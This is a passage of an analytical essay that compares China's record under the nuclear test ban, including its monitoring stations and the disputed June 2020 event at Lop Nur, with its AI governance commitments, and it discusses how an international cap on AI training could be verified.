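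In 2025 the CTBTO still listed argon-37 measurement, artificial seismic surveys and drilling among the gaps in its capabilities, though it was working on all three. These methods would be especially important after a small decoupled test. An exercise in Namibia could test the equipment and procedures, but not how inspectors would cope with a government that disputed the area or closed off its most suspicious tunnels, because Namibia has ratified the treaty and invited the teams.

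### What states could do voluntarily

Visits to test sites would be the closest substitute for inspections. In February 2026 Rusten recommended that China, Russia and the United States each make their test sites more transparent to the others. Washington reportedly raised such visits with Beijing later that year, but neither government has announced any. Russia also has a reason to want access, since it has questioned American chemical explosions in Nevada in 2023 and 2024.

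A visit to Lop Nur now would reveal little about June 2020, because any short-lived radioactive gases from a test would have decayed. It could help outsiders understand the new tunnels and shafts, especially if they returned regularly. China would have to show foreigners a military site, and the United States would have to do the same in Nevada.

Neutron detectors would address the dispute over zero yield more directly, because detectors close enough to an experiment to count its neutrons can show whether it became supercritical. The head of the US nuclear security agency publicly proposed such monitoring in June 2023, and American laboratories have studied how to do it at their underground site in Nevada. Rusten mentions no Chinese or Russian reply. The detectors would cover only the experiments they were placed beside, so a government could still cheat in another tunnel.

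Seismic stations near the test sites would make that harder. According to Yeaw, China has refused to allow them close to Lop Nur. It would be less intrusive for China to share data from one of its existing stations in Xinjiang. The treaty has a procedure for countries to add such national stations to the system voluntarily. China could offer something similar before the treaty enters into force, without letting foreigners near the site.

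Notice of large chemical explosions would be easier to arrange. Under the treaty, members are asked but not obliged to report single blasts of 300 tonnes or more. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes these reports in its summary of the treaty, so it seems to accept the principle. Osugi suggests that advance notice might have prevented the suspicion over June 2020, but the treaty's threshold was probably too high for that. NORSAR estimated that the event, if it was an explosion, was 3 to 15 tonnes, so China would have had no reason to report it even if it was a single chemical blast. To be useful in such cases, the threshold at test sites would have to be about a tonne, which would also cover the American experiments that Russia has questioned.

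Technical talks would require the least openness. Rusten proposes private discussions among diplomats, experts and weapons laboratories about how each country interprets its moratorium. China and Russia both attended the five-power meeting of October 2026, so neither rejects such contacts outright. In further talks, the governments could first agree on which experiments the moratoria forbid, since neutron detectors would be of little use without a shared definition of a violation.

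China's own seismic recordings would probably reveal more about June 2020 than any visit. The recordings do not decay, so China could still release them long after the last useful gas has gone.

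## What China has signed on AI and how far it binds

Since 2023 China has endorsed international texts on the safety of advanced AI models, military AI and help for developing countries. Only one of these is a treaty, and it sets up an organisation but does not limit what members may build or use. As far as is known, none of the texts gives outsiders a right to check what China does.

### Declarations at the AI summits

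Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration does not limit any model or require signatories to report anything, so a signatory could hardly break it except by refusing all contact.

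On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing models. This session came closest to checking developers' claims. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. The list includes neither China nor any Chinese company, and it does not show whether China declined or Britain left it out.

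China did follow up on the research side of the declaration. It nominated an expert to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the summit. In February 2025 Chinese institutions also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, but it is a network of research bodies rather than a state agency that tests models.

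At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out at what point a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The United States signed their statement. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 others, but it offered only voluntary initiatives.

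China's choices could equally reflect a reluctance to accept specific safety thresholds or a dislike of texts drafted by the United States and its allies, because the Seoul statement combined the two. China's response to a detailed safety text from the United Nations would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments have held a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the first document, a "call to action" agreed in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the new document, and neither China nor the United States did.

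The blueprint included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China can hardly have rejected the blueprint over that principle, because Xi Jinping affirmed it with Joe Biden two months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. American officials had been pressing China for such a statement for months, so it was a real change in China's public position.

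The Lima statement is a political commitment, and neither side proposed a way to verify it. It concerns how orders pass through a country's nuclear command, and satellites and sensors cannot observe that. If China connected AI to its early warning systems but left the final order to a person, it would arguably still keep its word, even if that person had only minutes to judge the software's output.

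China has spoken about autonomous weapons for longer. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. In a position paper that year, it listed five features that such a weapon would have:

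- a lethal payload
- no human intervention at any stage of its use
- no means of stopping it once it has started
- indiscriminate effects
- an ability to learn and to expand its functions beyond what humans expect

Under that definition, a drone that chose and attacked its own targets would escape the ban if its operator could call it back. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little. In later papers China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which a treaty should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which states should regulate. China says it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe. The United States has long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but in December 2023 it voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about them, while China abstained.

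China at first demanded a wider ban on nuclear tests than the other powers wanted, but it has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons so narrow that it might not cover any weapon now in use.

### The understandings with the United States in 2026

China and the United States have both confirmed that they agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Only American officials have described a further agreement on military AI, reached in November.

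The September agreement came out of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, at the end. Xi and Trump met in Washington four days later. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

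Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement. The ministry added that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to disclose. Without those details, nobody could show that China had failed to report something.

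The White House also announced that the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials have kept calling it AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did so on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), and Xi did in November. The name itself matters little, but the difference is a reason to compare American and Chinese accounts of what China has agreed to.

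The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again, Bessent hoped to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. Sharing methods would be useful, but neither government would learn from it how the other's models had performed. On 10 November he was still describing the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

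Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrower one could allow software to choose every target in a campaign as long as a general had ordered it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

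The Chinese account does not mention it. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but he does not refer to weapons or military decisions. Bessent may have described an agreement that China preferred not to publicise, or he may have turned Xi's general remark into something more definite. Both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting in 2024, so China does not always leave such promises out of its own accounts.

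An understanding that only one side has described would be very hard to treat as legally binding. No Chinese leader has publicly made this promise, whereas France publicly promised to stop its atmospheric tests.

The United States was not pressing for stricter terms either. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). So the vagueness of the 2026 understandings is poor evidence that China refused firmer terms.

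### The organisation China founded

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles that includes respect for national sovereignty and support for an international AI institution under the United Nations. It is a Chinese policy document that other states did not negotiate or sign. At the General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries use AI. Neither is binding.

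China turned part of Xi's initiative into an institution on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative.

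Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Russia, Brazil and South Africa have joined, but the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India have not, so most of the governments whose companies compete with China's in advanced AI are outside.

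Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the organization's founding agreement a treaty, which makes it the most formal commitment China has made on AI. But it requires little of its members. SESEC describes a council that makes decisions, a secretariat that carries them out, and three priorities: providing training and technology to developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. Members also declare that they want AI to be safe, but SESEC mentions no inspectors and no safety standard that members must meet.

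WAICO's structure resembles the CTBTO's on paper, but WAICO has no ban to verify. Its council can set up subsidiary bodies, so members could later create one to test models or collect incident reports. As founder and host, China would have great influence over that decision, and a refusal would be hard to blame on anyone else.

For now, the promises that outsiders can check are about aid. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that developing countries were offered 5,000 training places at the conference held alongside the launch. Those governments will know in a few years whether China has provided the places.

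### Promises by Chinese companies

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including one Chinese model developer, Zhipu. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough.

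In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit deadline, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. Several non-Chinese signatories had also missed the deadline. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed the commitments, published a detailed framework with a Chinese consultancy.

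In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their practices. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for companies that ignore them.

Chinese law is much stricter. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the state. The rules deal heavily with political content, which matters less to other countries than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But they show that the Chinese government can make developers submit to tests before release when it wants to.

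### The commitments side by side

| Text | China | United States | Legally binding? | Reporting or monitoring | What China did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Stayed out of the 2024 and 2026 texts |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Author | No | No | None | Founded WAICO |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Joined the scientific review |
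| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | No | None | Signed the Paris text instead |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Three companies | Many companies | No | Companies publish their own frameworks | No framework from the three by March 2025 |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | No | Yes | No | None | Accepted its nuclear principle in Lima |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Outsiders cannot check |
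| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | None | Endorsed the New Delhi text |
| REAIM document, February 2026 | No | No | No | None | Discussed military AI with Washington, by the American account |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Too general to check |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Yes | No | Treaty | Council and secretariat, no known inspections | Hosts the headquarters |
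| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No known binding text | Alerts, on terms not published | No public record of its use |
| Military AI understanding, November 2026 | Only by the American account | Yes | No | None | Left it out of its own account |

China endorsed four of the seven texts from the two series of summits and the United States endorsed five, including three that China also endorsed. China has tended to join general texts with many signatories, and to stay out when a smaller group led by American allies wanted more detail. The United States has become less willing to join since Trump returned to office, so China is no longer clearly the more reluctant of the two.

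None of these texts puts China in the position it holds on the test ban, because nobody has offered it an AI treaty with real limits and outside monitoring. The nearest case in China's record is WAICO, whose treaty it has signed. A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose would apply, but a treaty setting up an organisation for cooperation contains very little that a state could violate.

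The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is closer in legal form to the test ban treaty. Its members must report on how they apply it within two years of joining, and regularly after that. But the convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. China took no part in drafting it and could join only by invitation, so its absence is weak evidence of its attitude. The United States signed the convention on the opening day, in September 2024, but has not ratified it, which is also China's position on the test ban treaty.

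### How Chinese officials and scholars describe verification

Chinese officials who write about checking AI usually mean that a government should check its own developers. The 2023 initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for tests that match the level of risk. The action plan that the government published in July 2025 adds proposals to share information about threats and set up an emergency response system. Neither document proposes that states inspect each other's laboratories or data centres.

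Guo said in September 2026 that China was willing to continue its dialogue with Washington and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more "communication and coordination". These calls for dialogue and cooperation do not commit China to verification, though they do not rule it out.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese and Western researchers issued a joint statement in Venice. They called for international funds to develop verification methods that protect commercial and state secrets. Governments would first use these methods to confirm a developer's test results and safety measures. Later, they might use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and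 others called for "red lines" that governments could verify.

These scientists spoke for themselves, and the Chinese government has not adopted their proposal. But Yao is one of China's most respected computer scientists, and the second meeting took place in China at the same time as the government's AI conference, so officials evidently do not forbid discussion of the subject.

American chip controls may make China more cautious about foreign monitoring. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Foreign monitors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre to estimate how large a model it could train would also learn whether any had evaded those controls. China would have at least as much reason to fear spying as it had in the test ban talks, unless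 the two governments first agreed on how monitors could use the information.

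## How far the test ban record predicts conduct under AI agreements

No AI agreement yet sets a limit that China could break, so the test ban record can only suggest how China would behave under one. The comparison would matter most for an agreement to pause or cap the training of the most advanced models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one such proposal, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters.

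### Four predictions

China signed the test ban on the day it opened for signature, after finishing its last tests and when almost every other government supported the treaty. If it treated an AI cap the same way, it would contest the details for most of the negotiations, let its developers complete the training runs they most wanted, and sign when nearly everyone else did. A burst of large Chinese training runs in the last year of the talks would fit this pattern. An offer to stop before the talks ended, or a refusal to sign a cap that the United States and most developing countries had accepted, would be evidence against the pattern.

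China would probably also put off ratifying an AI agreement for as long as the United States did. Its officials might promise early ratification and later speak only of preparations, as they have with the test ban. If China ratified before the Senate acted, that would count against this prediction. China did ratify the High Seas Treaty in 2025, when the United States had only signed it, but that treaty does not limit weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, and China ratified it in the same year as the United States and has admitted international inspectors since.

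More than seventeen years passed between China's signature of the test ban and the first regular data from its monitoring stations, and its seismic readings still reach Vienna through Beijing. Under an AI agreement, China might likewise accept monitoring devices in principle, take years to install them, and send their readings through a national centre that could cut them off. This prediction would be too pessimistic if the devices sent data straight abroad within a year of signature, and too optimistic if China refused to admit any.

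China has kept the test ban where a violation would be obvious, and the dispute is about explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, it would build no giant secret data centre, but other governments would suspect it, perhaps wrongly, of using smaller sites that they could not find. This prediction would be wrong if a very large hidden site were discovered, or if China quickly settled a dispute over a small site by letting inspectors in.

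All four predictions describe a single treaty, so we should expect them to fit it. The chemical weapons case suggests that China may be slow on monitoring when a treaty is not in force, rather than because of its attitude to inspectors in general.

### What signing without ratifying reveals

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the scholarly explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog stresses that several causes can apply at once. China's signature on an AI agreement would therefore not reveal its motive, just as its 1996 signature on the test ban treaty did not.

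Signatures can sometimes help bring about ratification. *Signaling by Signature*, which uses data on 126 environmental agreements, argues that when many well-informed governments sign a treaty, domestic opponents may conclude that the issue is important and let ratification go ahead. China has not ratified the test ban, even though more than 180 states have signed it. One likely reason is that the argument fits countries where one group signs treaties and another can block ratification, whereas in China the Communist Party's leaders decide whether to sign and whether to ratify.

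The United States fits that description better. Bang (2010) examined why American presidents sign environmental treaties that the Senate then fails to approve, including whether divided government and elections cause "involuntary" defection. An unratified American signature may therefore be weak evidence of what the president who signed it intended. China's is stronger evidence, because its leaders could ratify the treaty if they wanted to. It suggests that they want to keep the option of testing, but not that they would test in secret.

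Political scientists also disagree about whether treaties change what governments do. States generally comply with treaties they join, but von Stein (2005) asks in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* whether they comply because of the legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A treaty that attracts only governments already willing to obey it "screens" them without constraining them. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both, and questioned von Stein's statistical method.

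China's timing in 1996 looks like screening, since it signed only when it was ready to stop testing. Its conduct since then is harder to interpret because outsiders do not know how often its leaders have wanted to test. If the United States resumed nuclear test explosions and China did not follow, that would be much better evidence that the commitment constrains China. Similarly, a Chinese signature on an AI cap would mean most if Chinese developers were clearly able and eager to exceed the cap.

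Researchers still disagree about how much even the far older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varied results and questions whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* presents the case that the treaty reduces uncertainty about other states and so makes cheating less attractive. It adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Because those safeguards include inspections under a treaty in force, this record is much stronger evidence for trusting inspected commitments than for trusting signatures alone.

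### An illustrative calculation

Imagine two kinds of government. A hedger means to comply but keeps its options open. A cheater signs for the sake of its reputation and breaks the ban whenever it expects nobody to notice. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that a government is a cheater:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence from a cheater / probability of the evidence from a hedger)

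The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. The starting assumption is a 50 per cent chance that China is a cheater. If a hedger would leave the treaty unratified with a probability of 80 per cent and a cheater with a probability of 90 per cent, a cheater is 1.125 times as likely to do so. Thirty years without ratification therefore raise the chance that China is a cheater from 50 to 53 per cent.

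The same calculation would raise the estimated probability that the United States is a cheater by 3 percentage points, and even that would be too much, since the Senate, not the president, rejected the treaty. Non-ratification helps distinguish both countries from a government that is ready to give up testing for good, but it barely helps distinguish a hedger from a cheater.

China's monitoring stations are slightly better evidence. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a hedger would host and connect them, and a 50 per cent chance that a cheater would. The gap is small because a cheater would risk little by hosting stations far from its test site and unlikely to detect small explosions there. Dividing the cheater's probability by the hedger's gives a ratio of 0.71, which lowers the chance that China is a cheater from 53 to 45 per cent.

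The event of June 2020 could matter far more. Let *q* be the probability that it was a Chinese nuclear test. Suppose such a test is 25 times as likely from a cheater as from a hedger, which might have had an accident during a safety experiment or misjudged where the legal limit lay. If China certainly tested, the chance that it is a cheater rises to 95 per cent. If the event was certainly an earthquake, the chance stays at about 45 per cent, because one innocent tremor reveals almost nothing about what China did on other days. In between:

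P(cheater) = 0.95*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a reader who trusts China more at the outset.

| Probability that the 2020 event was a nuclear test | Chance of a cheater, starting from 50% | Chance of a cheater, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% |

Raising *q* from 10 to 90 per cent adds at least 40 points to the answer, while the missing ratification changes it by at most 3. Disputes about whether China's test ban record makes it trustworthy are therefore mostly about one weak seismic signal and whatever unpublished intelligence the United States has.

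It is easy to count distrust twice in this calculation. A reader who already suspects China will tend to think the event was a test, and may then cite the test as independent proof that the suspicion was right. The estimate of *q* has to reflect both the starting odds and the physical evidence, and it should not then be used to raise those odds.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. These works often cite differences between the two technologies: AI is software rather than a physical material, it develops faster, private companies lead the work, and no event like Hiroshima has united governments about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would fail. But some of these differences are serious problems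 for predictions about China.

China had tested so much less than the United States by 1996 that a few small secret tests could hardly have let it catch up and pull ahead. In AI the two countries are much closer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. A secret advance might put China ahead, so it would have more to gain from cheating on an AI cap than it had from secret tests at Lop Nur. A government that only hedged under the test ban could therefore decide to cheat under an AI cap. American leaders would face a similar temptation if they thought China was about to catch up.

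An AI cap would also preserve the American lead. China's weapons scientists complained in 1993 that a test ban would similarly freeze their inferiority. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would entrench American dominance. China might therefore resist an AI cap harder than it resisted the test ban, or demand access to chips in return.

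Slow monitoring does far more harm under an AI agreement because AI advances so quickly. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. Both sides' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after 24 months a secret sprint would take only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. China took about eleven times as long to begin sending regular data under the test ban.

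The date depends on assumed costs and benefits, so it is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, which is longer than any of these examples allows.

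The comparison is also complicated because the army controls nuclear testing, while companies train most of China's leading AI models. Beijing can impose rules on these companies, as its registration system for AI services shows, but it might not know about every violation. If a company were caught breaking an agreed cap, that would not prove that the government had meant to cheat, whereas a nuclear test could hardly take place without official approval.

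Companies also employ many people who could reveal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods that governments could introduce soonest. These would probably work less well in China. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that a US senator and supporters of the American seismologist Youlin Chen say China has held him since November 2024 on spying charges. Whether or not the charges are true, a Chinese engineer who knew of the case might hesitate to talk to foreign inspectors.

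### What foreign monitors could see

Training a large model takes weeks or months, unlike a nuclear explosion, and produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves that an explosion sends across borders. But inspectors would have more time to find evidence of training, because it would not decay like the radioactive traces of a nuclear test. A data centre would probably still be standing when they arrived, and months of electricity records might show how heavily it had been used.

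*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no equivalent way to detect an AI model's harmful effects before they occur. This is a strong objection to an agreement that bans dangerous capabilities. It is a weaker objection to a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips without predicting what a model will do.

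Governments would have to check both the data centres a country declared and any it had hidden. Baker and colleagues describe six mostly independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence. For now, a determined government could probably get round the chip features and interception devices, because engineers have not built or tested many of them.

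Hidden data centres look harder to detect than nuclear tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A site of that size needs conspicuously more cooling equipment than other buildings as small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips would resemble that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. If a government actively concealed its sites, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

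The methods also differ in how much help they need from the host country. Satellites need none, aircraft need access to airspace, and monitoring power consumption needs the electricity company's cooperation. Foreign governments could therefore watch for China's largest sites without its help, as they do for large explosions, but finding smaller ones would again depend on data that China controls.

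Those data could reveal even small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with just 16 H100 chips would use about as much electricity as 20 American households. It would run day and night, unlike most businesses, so a utility could easily spot it if it had its own meter. British Columbia's power company cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 per cent by similarly comparing feeder lines and meters. But an operator could hide the chips behind a larger business's meter. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding such sites in the United States would take on the order of 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out.

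Parshall mainly considers private evaders in a country whose government wants to find them. If the Chinese government were hiding the chips itself, it could alter the records, because state-owned companies run the country's grid. Grid data would therefore help Beijing police its companies much more than it would help Washington police Beijing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would check each other's domestic enforcement.

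Monitors have become better at detecting small nuclear explosions over time, but an AI agreement could start with good detection and lose it within a few years. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so a violation could take place at ever smaller sites.

### The case for optimism and the case for pessimism

An optimist can point out that China's leaders overruled their army to sign the test ban. They have apparently allowed no large explosion since and have accepted monitoring stations on Chinese soil, although no treaty in force required either. An AI cap would give both countries a direct interest in complying if they believed uncontrolled AI endangered them too. In Gan's model, a mutual pause benefits each side because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs without changing who is ahead.

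A pessimist would reply that China stopped testing only after six tests in quick succession, and that a rival's hidden test could never have harmed it as much as a rival's lead in advanced AI might. The monitoring stations China allowed on its territory could not have detected a small explosion at Lop Nur. Chinese leaders would also have to believe the danger from AI was real. If they thought Washington was exaggerating it to protect American companies, they would see little gain in a pause.

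The pessimistic case starts from the suspicion that China exploits whatever monitors cannot see. If the 2020 event was a nuclear test, China broke a ban it publicly supported, and denied doing so, for a modest military benefit. Cheating on an AI agreement would bring a larger benefit and become easier to hide as algorithms improved. China could also delay monitoring by a year or two without openly refusing it, and in Gan's main example a delay of that length could outlast the agreement.

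But the pessimist has to assume that the event was a test, which the public evidence does not establish. China's delays also had few consequences while the treaty was not in force, and China began sending data soon after the 2013 agreement, which suggests that it can move fast when its leaders have a reason to. The optimist's reply is weaker on small hidden sites, since China's past conduct gives no reassurance about them and current technology gives only a little.

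### What each side would write into an agreement

Neither optimists nor pessimists should want to copy the test ban's entry-into-force rule, which lets any of 44 states block the treaty. An optimist might let an AI agreement take effect once the United States and China had both ratified it, so that neither would fear being bound alone. The Senate could still block that agreement. A pessimist might prefer one that the two governments could bring into force without the Senate, though a later president could abandon it more easily.

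The test ban also gives signatories little reason to ratify, because they already have a seat in the CTBTO and access to the monitoring network's data. Under an AI agreement, a pessimist would withhold something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, until China had ratified and the monitors were working. An optimist might worry that this condition would make the agreement look like an American tool for controlling China's industry.

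The agreement might not last even after it entered into force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

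Provisional monitoring is the part of the test ban that both sides could most readily adopt. The CTBTO built most of its network without a treaty in force, and governments could likewise start installing devices in data centres as soon as they signed an AI agreement, or earlier in pilot projects. At first, monitoring might only confirm where the chips were, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as a separate task from checking what known chips are doing. A pessimist would add a deadline for installing the devices and let the cap lapse if either side missed it, since one country should not have to pause while waiting for the other's monitors.

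Negotiators of an AI agreement should pay more attention to the terms for data than the test ban's negotiators did in 1996. To avoid a repeat of the long period when China's stations sent no data, the agreement should settle contracts, customs rules and repairs before the cap begins. An optimist would try to remove China's reasons for controlling the data by using devices that confirm compliance without exposing a company's models or code, while a pessimist would require each device to send an authenticated copy of its data directly to the other side.

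Both should also define what happens when the data stop. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An unexplained gap of a week, for example, could automatically trigger an inspection. Governments easily leave such matters open, as they have with the new US-China channel for AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it is unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

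Under the test ban, inspections must wait for every required ratification. An AI agreement should avoid this delay, and it could allow inspections from the day of signature because governments can agree to apply parts of a treaty provisionally. An optimist might start with visits by invitation to declared data centres, which would let Chinese officials see how inspectors handled secrets. A pessimist would insist on short-notice visits to undeclared sites from the beginning, because a cheater would work there.

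An on-site inspection under an AI agreement should not need the council vote that the test ban requires. With only two main parties, each could have the right to a fixed number of inspections a year without first proving its suspicion. China could then inspect American sites too, and Washington would have to decide whether it could accept that.
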